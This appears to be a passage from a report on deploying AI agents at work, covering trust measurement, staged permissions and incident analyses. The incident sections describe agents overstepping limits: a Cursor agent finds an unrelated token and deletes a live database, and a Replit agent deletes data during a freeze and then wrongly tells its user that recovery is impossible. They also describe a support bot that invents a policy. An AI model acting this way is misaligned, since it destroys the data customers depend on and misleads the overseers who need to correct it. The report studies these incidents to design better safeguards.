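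The companies said that the most valuable uses of AI often meant reorganising roles around it. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reports one approach, which was to move people to work that AI cannot do yet. Jobs designed this way may not last long. For example, if a team lead's most important task is judging whether a coat is worn or faulty, a better model could take over that task, and whoever designed the job would have to decide again what the lead should do.

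Reorganising work can also shift checking onto other people. Some employees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that heavy users send to their colleagues. One IT team received seven pages of generated instructions. A message that takes the sender seconds may take each reader more than ten minutes to understand. If 200 people each spend ten minutes on one email, the company loses 33 hours. Anthropic's reading-time estimates exclude this time because they cover only what a person's own agents write.

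Unchecked AI output can do more damage when colleagues rely on it. At one company, the chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts used outdated assumptions. The operator who produced the forecasts was best placed to check those assumptions, since the officer saw only the result.

### Who maintains the tools that employees build

Agents let people write software without knowing how to program. In 虎嗅网's account of the interviews, a former airport operations manager built a program that tracks vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant built one that monitors filtration rates. Neither knew that the programming language they were using was called Python until Claude told them. Both presumably understood better than an outside programmer what the software had to do.

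They may still be unable to repair it. Suppose the retailer's team lead spends four hours with a coding agent building a daily report of refunds by product. Six months later, the payment system starts using new product codes, and the report shows no lamp refunds. The lead may wrongly conclude that there were none. Someone has to check the report against the payment records regularly. If that takes an hour a month, the checks will take 36 hours over three years, nine times as long as building the report.

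The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI, but decided against it after a similar calculation. Companies can deal with the problem without banning such tools. An architect could require each tool to have an accountable owner and a test that runs whenever the systems it depends on change, and could retire any tool whose owner has left.

That only works if the architect knows the tool exists, but employees have reasons to hide their automations. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, interviewees said 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they gained walking their dogs.

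A hidden agent has an operator but no supervisor or architect. If a clerk uses one to answer complaints, nobody else has set its limits or will see its mistakes until a customer objects. Closer monitoring of staff could make this worse. Some managers in the study used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask employees why their efficiency had dropped, and Cawley reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. A company might learn more by letting employees who register their agents keep some of the time those agents save, though the study did not test this.

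### How juniors learn to judge work they no longer do

Junior lawyers have traditionally learned partly by writing first drafts for senior lawyers to correct. AI can now write some of those drafts. Law firms in the study responded by having juniors and seniors review the AI's draft together, so that juniors could still learn what the seniors look for.

This gives juniors quick feedback, which probably helps, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. But reviewing a draft doesn't give them practice in deciding for themselves what a contract needs. A lawyer who has only reviewed finished drafts may be good at spotting badly worded clauses but not missing ones. The interviews don't establish whether this happens, and it may take years to find out.

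Joint review also takes up senior lawyers' time. Half an hour on each of eight drafts a week adds up to four hours, a tenth of a senior's working week. Some of this teaching used to happen informally when juniors asked questions, but in 2025 a senior employee at Anthropic reported that juniors were asking fewer because people now asked Claude first.

A company can avoid these costs by hiring people another employer has trained. If most companies do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire, which is Hochstein's main worry about the fall in junior engineers. Anthropic has given staff shares, tracked which jobs are at risk and moved people into new roles. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, since they protect only current employees.

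The retailer could prepare its next team lead by having a new clerk and the current lead each decide ten cases a day without seeing the agent's answer, then compare their reasons. At five minutes a case, this would take each of them 50 minutes a day. The retailer would have to treat that time as training, because the agent could have settled most of those cases alone.

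## How trust is built and measured

A company can gather evidence about trust by testing the agent, asking people how much they trust it, or observing how they use its work. To test a refund agent, a clerk and a team lead can decide refunds without seeing its answers, then compare their decisions with the agent's to find out how often it is right. These methods may give different results. A lead might report high trust in the agent and approve most of its mistakes, while nobody at the retailer knows its error rate.

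### What trust questionnaires ask

The most widely used trust questionnaire began as research for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built it from everyday words instead of a theory of trust (*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, 1998). Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped them choose 96 words. Then 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and in a final experiment participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers grouped the words into clusters and used these to write 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People rate each statement from 1 to 7. The trust score is the average after reversing the ratings for the five negative statements.

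*Trust in Automation* (HRI Scale Database, 2025), an expert review of the questionnaire, notes that the researchers tested single words and may never have tested the finished statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues have since tested the statements on AI systems in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). Some participants read about an AI assistant that had recommended a good phone plan, and others about one that had recommended a plan with poor reception. Average trust was 5.0 for the good assistant, 3.4 for the bad one, and 2.8 for one that had put sponsored plans first without saying so. The questionnaire therefore seems to detect both incompetence and dishonesty.

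Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But the participants had only read about these systems, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act as they intend. The questionnaire may also overstate trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that ratings skewed positive, so a score slightly above the middle may be weak evidence of trust.

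Twelve statements are too many for a weekly survey, so McGrath and colleagues shortened the list to three: the person is confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. A company could ask its team leads to rate these every month and compare the scores with the agent's error rate. If a lead's score rose from 4 to 6 while the error rate stayed the same, the lead might simply have got used to the agent.

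Researchers have begun to adapt these questionnaires to newer AI. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) keeps Jian and colleagues' statements but replaces "the system" with "this AI agent". *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a six-item scale, tested on 1,000 people in the US, that measures trust in language models people talk to rather than agents that act for them.

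A single trust score for the whole agent hides differences between tasks. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It also defines resolution, which is how much trust varies between good and bad performance, and functional specificity, which is how well trust distinguishes one function from another.

Suppose 540 of the refund agent's 600 daily cases are late parcels, of which it gets 0.5% wrong, and 60 are claims for faulty clothing, of which it gets 15% wrong. It makes about 12 mistakes a day, or 2% overall. A lead who believes the agent is 98% reliable is right on average, but trusts it slightly too little on parcels and far too much on clothing. A random sample of 20 cases would contain 0.4 errors on average, compared with three in a sample of 20 clothing claims.

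One remedy is to ask people for a numerical estimate for each task. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to trust questionnaires, describes scales for robots on which people estimate how much of the time the robot will meet a given criterion. Unlike a score of 5 out of 7, such an estimate can be checked against actual results. For example, a lead who thinks the agent gets 98% of clothing claims right can compare that figure with a checked sample.

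### What recent surveys found

Surveys of trust in agents mostly reach programmers, and many come from companies with something to sell. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on 1,100 developers and other professionals who responded in late April. Stack Overflow runs a question-and-answer site for programmers and also sells data that it markets as a way to improve trust in AI. In the most quoted results, reported by Salivio (2026) in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 82% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents and 77% about security and data privacy. The summary above Salivio's article applies the 82% to both concerns.

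In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 87% of respondents agreed with the statement "I am concerned about the accuracy of the information provided by AI agents". Agreement does not necessarily indicate low trust, since a sensible lead with an excellent agent might agree too. The statement also covers only information, and an agent that gives correct information can still pay the wrong customer.

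Strong agreement with the accuracy statement fell from 57% to 47% between the two surveys, while the share of respondents using agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. Experience may have made people less worried, but the surveys also reached different people. Our World in Data notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of developers.

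The April survey also covered what people let agents do, which is closer to a measure of reliance. Sixty-three percent of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. These figures are still self-reported, but they are better evidence of oversight than the 82% figure.

In October, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. The table shows how 14,304 people answered.

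| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer beginning with "I trust it", however many conditions followed. In 2025, people chose between trusting and distrusting the accuracy of AI's output, and 33% trusted it (31% according to the 2026 announcement). Someone who checks every line of an agent's code might have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

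Answers to a question whose wording barely changed suggest a much smaller shift. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools rose from 60% to 62%, although more were now very favourable. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about trust only 15 months earlier. Most of the swing probably comes from the new wording.

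### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Measuring trust by watching what people do avoids the problem of how questions are worded. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. People rely on the AI appropriately if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and act accordingly.

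The simplest measure is how often people accept the AI's answers, but it cannot show whether they accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Suppose a lead reviews 100 of the refund agent's decisions, each either to pay or to refuse, and the agent is right in 90. The lead accepts 88 of the right answers and seven of the ten wrong ones. The lead has therefore accepted 70% of the agent's errors, even though a 95% acceptance rate looks reasonable for an agent that is usually right. The table compares this lead with two others who also accept 95 answers.

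| Answers the lead accepts | Errors that pass | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right, 5 wrong | 50% | 0 | 95 |
| 88 right, 7 wrong | 70% | 2 | 91 |
| 85 right, 10 wrong | 100% | 5 | 85 |

The agent alone would have made 90 correct decisions out of 100. The lead in the middle row improves on that by one, and the lead in the bottom row makes the results worse. A reviewer with a 95% acceptance rate rejects only five decisions in 100, so at least five of the agent's ten errors get through. The share of users who turn on auto-approve is ambiguous for the same reason.

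Two other common measures record how far people move towards the AI's answer, but not whether they were right to do so. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore had people decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

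relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first

Suppose the lead in the middle row had first decided all 100 cases alone and got 88 right. In ten cases only the agent was right, and the lead switched to its answer in eight of them, for a relative AI reliance of 80%. In eight cases only the lead was right, and the lead kept the right answer in three of them, for a relative self-reliance of 38%. The agent made ten errors in all, and in the other two the lead had made the same mistake.

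The lead or the agent was right in 98 cases, but their joint decision was right in only 91. The lead gave up five correct decisions after seeing the agent's answer, so asking the lead for a reason before any change might help. The two cases that both got wrong need a different remedy, such as training or a second reviewer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that when a person and an AI agree from the start, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI.

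These measures require someone to establish the right answers, which may take a second experienced reviewer when a refund for a coat is disputed. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI, so the typical rates may not apply to a team lead who has handled refunds for years. The experiments also concern advice that a person sees before anything happens, whereas when the refund agent pays by itself, the lead relies on it by not opening the case.

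### What an error-free record shows

Testing the agent can show how much reliance it deserves. Suppose the lead carefully checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

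(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a retailer checks 300 of an AI agent's refunds and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives this limit approximately, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If a team lead needs half a minute to check each case, 300 cases take two and a half hours and 3,000 take 25 hours.

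A good agent can easily fail this test, since one that is wrong 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. The retailer can allow for some errors if it checks more cases. One error in 473 cases, or two in 628, also puts the rate below 1% with the same confidence. But the retailer should choose the number of cases in advance. If it restarts the count after every error and waits for 300 correct refunds in a row, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will pass after about 1,940 cases on average, or a little over three days at 600 cases a day.

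The calculation also assumes that the lead notices every error. If the lead catches only 30% of errors, as in the middle row of the table, 300 cases with no errors found show only that the error rate is below about 3.3%. Tired reviewers miss more errors, so their records will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Three further assumptions are easy to break:

- **The cases are independent.** If 200 of the 300 refunds concern the same faulty batch of kettles, the agent has mostly solved one problem 200 times.
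- **The mix of cases stays the same.** If only three of the 300 refunds were for clothing, the record rules out only error rates above 63% for clothing. A retailer that tests the agent in October knows little about how it will handle returned Christmas presents.
- **The agent doesn't change.** A new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool may cause errors that the old version never made. If the lead checks 50 cases a day, collecting 3,000 takes 60 days, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

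Rare, expensive errors are a problem even if all three assumptions hold. Suppose that once in 2,000 refunds the agent misplaces a decimal point and pays $4,500 for a $45 kettle. It has an 86% chance of handling 300 cases without making that mistake. At 600 refunds a day, the mistake would cost the retailer about $1,300 a day on average, whereas overpaying 1% of customers by $9 would cost $54. A clean record is much better evidence about the small, common error than about the large, rare one. To guard against the large error, the designer should rely on a limit in the payment tool, which works however rarely the error occurs.

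### Widening permission in stages

A company can use such records to give an agent more freedom step by step. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing checks as an agent proves reliable, but their recommendation doesn't specify how much proof each step needs. The retailer might apply the following scheme separately to each kind of claim, such as parcels or clothing.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Evidence needed to move on |
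|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Recommends a decision | The clerk decides before seeing the recommendation, then pays | At most 3 errors in 100 cases |
| Approval | Prepares the refund | The lead approves or rejects each one | No errors in 300 cases, or at most 2 in 628 |
| Sampling | Pays without asking | The lead checks 50 random cases a day | No errors in 3,000 cases |
| Exceptions only | Pays without asking | The lead handles escalations and checks 10 random cases a day | None, as this is the last stage |

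The standard can be loose at the start because a person still approves every payment at the next stage, but it needs to be much stricter before the lead stops approving payments. Some kinds of claim should never reach the last stage. With 60 clothing claims a day and an error rate of 15%, the agent would probably stay at the suggestion-only stage until somebody improved it.

The scheme also needs a rule for moving an agent back a stage. Doing so after any error would be too strict, because even an agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time makes at least one error in 78% of batches of 300. If it takes four or more errors in 300 checked cases to move an agent back, that agent goes back in about 7% of batches, while one that is wrong 2% of the time goes back in about 85%. A serious error, such as paying a claim that mentions an injury, should send the agent back to approval immediately, whatever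 the count.

This rule is also why the last stage keeps ten random checks a day. Suppose an update makes the agent wrong in 5% of cases, or 30 a day. With 50 checks a day, the lead finds the fourth error after about a day and a half, by which time the agent has made roughly 50 wrong payments. With ten checks, it takes about eight days and 240 wrong payments. With no random checks, the retailer would have to rely on complaints, and overpaid customers rarely complain.

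A change of model should be enough on its own to return the agent to the approval stage. The designer can shorten that stage by first running the new model on several hundred old cases with known answers, without letting it pay anyone. This test takes little of the lead's time, but it can't show how the model will handle a product the retailer has only just started selling.

The arithmetic behind these stages is sound, but it doesn't show that people would follow them well or that the retailer would lose less money. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measure each decision separately and that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. The developers at Zup went through similar stages, but they moved on when they felt confident in the agent rather than after counting its errors.

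People already seem to decide task by task what to delegate to AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. They appear to give AI more freedom where they can judge its work and less where a mistake would affect customers.

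There is some reason to start cautiously. In the review's experiments, a poor first impression of an AI made people's later reliance on it less appropriate. An agent's early mistakes do less damage if it only makes suggestions, although the clerk still sees the mistakes and may distrust the agent for longer than they justify.

### More trust or calibrated trust?

Companies that sell or promote AI often treat low trust as an obstacle. In *Building trust to scale AI*, McKinsey interviews Stack Overflow's chief executive about why adoption has outpaced trust. Microsoft worked with MIT Technology Review Insights on an "Agent Confidence Index", for which 300 technical experts ranked their confidence in agents on 101 tasks. Average confidence was 64 out of 100. Microsoft invites its customers to learn from the tasks where confidence is highest.

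Lee and See, like McGrath and colleagues, argue that trust should match what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system failed, until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when workers in paper mills rejected automated controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit.

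The two views agree when people trust an agent less than it deserves. Rechecking all 540 parcel claims would take the lead four and a half hours a day and find about three errors. At $40 each, those errors would cost $120, probably less than the lead's time, so persuading the lead to trust the agent more on parcels would save money. The 60 clothing claims take half an hour to check and contain nine errors, so more trust there would cost money. A general campaign to raise confidence in the agent would probably increase the lead's trust on both kinds of claim.

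The Microsoft index gives the experts' confidence but not the agents' error rates, so a score of 75 on a task could be too low or too high. Publishing the error rates alongside the scores would make the index a measure of how well the experts' confidence matches the agents' performance.

The disagreement also affects what designers build. Raees and Papangelis report that explanations of an AI's answer have often caused over-reliance, while second opinions and designs that make people think first did better. In the 2026 developer survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. Citations help if people open them, but unopened ones may only make a wrong answer look more reliable.

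Calibrating trust is difficult because it requires knowing how reliable the agent is. Lee and See point out that trust matters most where people can't observe a system directly, which is also where they have the least evidence of its reliability. For example, a team lead can't calibrate their trust to an error that occurs once in 2,000 refunds and hasn't happened yet. In such cases, it is more useful to ask how much the agent could lose before someone noticed, which the designer can estimate without measuring anyone's trust.

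When errors are more common, a company's goal affects what it counts as progress. If a redesigned approval screen raised the lead's acceptance rate from 95% to 98% while the agent was still wrong in ten cases out of 100, the lead could now catch at most two of those ten errors. A company aiming for more trust would still call the redesign a success.

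## Incident reports: which role could have prevented the damage

A retailer can learn from disasters at other companies, since it can't measure how its own agent would handle one that hasn't happened yet. A good incident report gives the order of events and the permissions the agent had, which may have been wider than anyone at the company realised.

Incident reports can't show how often agents cause damage. Ten published deletions could come from 1,000 risky sessions or from 100 million, because nobody publishes sessions where nothing went wrong. A company that restores its data in five minutes also has little reason to tell anyone, so the published cases are probably worse than typical.

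### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

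1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software where mistakes should not affect customers.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not work. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
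4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it. The newest one that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

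Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. But Crane had posted a public appeal to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Crane therefore spent most of the outage waiting for someone who could restore the data.

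Later summaries can omit such details. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, is dated the day after Railway recovered the data. Its AI-generated summary lists "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery.

### Where the accounts differ

Four days after the deletion, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about what the agent did but disagrees about the token and the backups.

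Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

Most of these narrower tokens are limited in where they work, not in what they can do. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live database. Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, but Abdelwahab mentions permissions that specific only for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

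Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps offsite copies for every customer in case of disaster, and that the deletion made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" on screen. Both accounts can be true, but the offsite copies were little use to PocketOS on Saturday morning if it didn't know they existed.

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a "legacy endpoint", an older way of sending commands to Railway. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through this older route were immediate. The lack of an undo was already known. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletions by this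 route were permanent, as the documentation stated.

Cursor's account of the incident is mostly missing. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its story contains no reply from either. Crane points to Cursor's documentation, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from damaging live systems. When Cursor introduced its automated checker a month later, its forum post *Auto-review Run Mode* told users to treat the checker as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

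Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and much weaker than the record of the commands it ran. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate text from patterns and that agents can be sycophantic, so an angry question may simply produce an apology. The agent also confessed to breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code. That rule didn't cover what it had done, because deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command.

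### Who could have stopped the deletion

The operator had asked for routine work in a test environment, which was reasonable. They could have prevented the deletion only at an approval prompt, and Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to show one. A prompt would have shown a command to delete a volume and a long identifier, but not that the volume held live data. A careful operator might still have asked why a login problem required deleting anything.

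A supervisor could not have stepped in during those nine seconds. An alert when the agent began looking for tokens in unrelated files might have given more warning, though Crane doesn't say how long the search took. A supervisor could have done more in the weeks before by trying to restore the database from a backup, and would probably have found that the newest separate copy was three months old.

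The architect's choices mattered most. The table considers them one at a time, supposing that everything else had stayed the same.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A token that can only manage domains | Railway rejects the deletion and PocketOS loses nothing |
| A token stored where the agent can't read it | The agent can't send the command, unless it finds another token |
| 48 hours to undo any deletion | PocketOS restores the volume itself, soon after noticing |
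| A daily backup with a different company | PocketOS loses up to a day of bookings instead of three months |
| A request to type the volume's name before deleting it | Perhaps no difference, since the agent could type it |
| More written rules for the agent | Uncertain, since the existing rules didn't stop it |

PocketOS decided where to keep its token and whether to have a separate backup, while Railway decided what tokens could do and whether a customer could undo a deletion. ABC News calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", but Cursor and Railway are separate companies, and neither could have changed the other's product.

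Abdelwahab points out that Railway already had many safeguards and that the agent "skipped past them" by using the older route. This is a problem for any architect who relies on limits built into a tool. The online retailer's payment tool rejects refunds over $100, but that limit doesn't protect the retailer if the refund agent can open a shared folder and find the accounts department's bank login. The architect has to consider everything the agent can reach, as well as the tools it is supposed to use.

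Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to every route, as it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). A delay has the advantage of letting companies' automated scripts continue to delete volumes with nobody present.

Abdelwahab's claim that the problem now "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes because customers depended on the database. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the deletion can no longer be undone. The delay gives a supervisor time to act only if somebody also checks for pending deletions at weekends.

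### A code freeze that existed only in words

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company community SaaStr, had a similar experience with an agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

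Lemkin was the operator, and his instruction was very clear, but it seems that no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was still working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything, and that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete live data. According to NDTV, Replit spent that weekend starting to separate customers' development databases from their live ones automatically, and promised Lemkin a refund. If Replit had separated them earlier, the agent could have ignored the freeze without touching the live records.

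The agent then made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work. He tried anyway and got the data back. He later told Fortune that, knowing how often AI gets such things wrong, he "would have challenged that."

At PocketOS, too, the loss first looked worse than it was. After an incident, a supervisor should therefore ask the hosting company or check the backup system to find out what can be recovered, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage. It would help to have the hosting company's phone number ready beforehand.

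### Amazon's outages

The facts are less settled in two disputes at Amazon. In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, the company's AI tools had "operator-level permissions", and Amazon required review by a second engineer only after the outage.

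Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, not AI. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action.

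If that default was on, an engineer approved the deletion; otherwise, somebody had chosen to let Kiro work without asking. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes an AWS employee as saying that engineers let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", which suggests the default was off. But the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon didn't address this in its statement, so it isn't clear whether the operator approved a bad action or never saw it.

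The other dispute concerns outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also said that safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established". Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which cites CNBC.

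Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, according to an Amazon blog post quoted by Fortune, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Yet Amazon also describes the cause as "unrelated to AI". These statements are consistent only if an agent's bad advice doesn't count as a cause once a person has acted on it.

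This case differs from the others because the agent changed nothing. The engineer had full control and could have checked how old the wiki page was. Someone responsible for the agent could also have removed outdated pages from its sources, which would have protected every engineer who asked it the same question.

### The disputed sign-off rule

After the outages, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's technology, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Fortune. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI.

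Amazon started a 90-day "code safety reset", according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Particle's news digest *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* reports that the reset covers about 335 critical systems and requires a second person to review code changes to the most important services.

Requiring a second person to review changes to important systems is probably better than requiring senior engineers to review only AI-assisted changes. The AI-only rule depends on engineers admitting that they used AI, and those in a hurry have a reason not to. It also leaves all the reviewing to a few people. If a senior engineer is responsible for six juniors who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take six hours a day. A rule based on the system's importance avoids both problems,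 although no published figures show whether either rule reduced outages.

Neither rule would necessarily have caught the bad advice from the wiki. A reviewer who consulted the same agent or wiki page would probably have agreed with the engineer.

### Agents outside programming

Database deletions are the most common published cases, partly because programmers adopted agents early and often write about what goes wrong. But an agent can do harm with far less access than it needs to delete a database. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page has an April 2025 entry on a customer support bot used by Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The bot reportedly invented a login policy, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

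That bot needed only permission to reply to customers, so narrower permissions would not have helped much. A team lead reading a sample of replies might have noticed the invented policy, and a sudden rise in login questions would have been a faster signal. The bot's designer could have required it to quote a published policy in any answer about the rules and pass the question to a person if it couldn't find one.

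Other cases look more like PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. In any industry, an architect can check whether an agent can reach every copy of something the company can't replace.

### Was it human error?

Amazon blamed "user error", and some readers of Crane's post blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the deletion partly to a decision to give an agent access to live systems. Information Age quotes Crane's answer: "Didn't give it access, it found it."

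The strongest argument for blaming "human error" is that agents can misuse only the permissions that people leave within their reach. Amazon argues that the same wrong permissions could have caused the same outage with any tool, or with none. That is true, but an agent can still make such an outage more likely by running more commands. If an engineer runs 50 commands a day and an agent runs 5,000, the agent will cause ten times as many outages even if each of its commands is ten times less likely to turn a wrong permission into an outage. Railway similarly argues in its changelog that agents take more turns than people and lack their sense of the difference between test and live systems.

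It also matters whether another competent person would probably have made the same mistake. With the PocketOS token, that seems likely, since Railway concedes that its set-up process steered people towards too much access. Leaving the token in an ordinary file was easier to avoid. When sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its systems, someone replied that customers should be fine if they didn't keep a key "in a random file like this guy did". PocketOS could also have avoided relying on backups that, according to the documentation, would be deleted with the volume, though few small companies read all of their host's documentation.

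The companies' responses support the view that the arrangement made the error likely. Railway added a delay, Replit separated its databases, and AWS reportedly made review by a second engineer mandatory. These changes would have been unnecessary if one person's carelessness fully explained each incident. Amazon also concedes that its systems allowed an error on the shopping site "to have broader impact than it should have". The changes don't prove what caused each incident, however, because companies may also add safeguards to reassure customers.

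These concessions deserve more weight than the rest of the companies' statements because everyone involved had a reason to blame someone else. Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway sells hosting, and Amazon sells Kiro.

Blaming the arrangement still holds people responsible, because people designed it. It shifts attention from the person using the agent to the architects, including those at the vendors, and to the agent's accountable owner. This can also be unfair in hindsight, because the missing safeguard is obvious after a deletion, but beforehand an architect has dozens of possible safeguards to choose from and can't build them all. The undo period is one of the easiest to justify, because Railway already had it on its dashboard.

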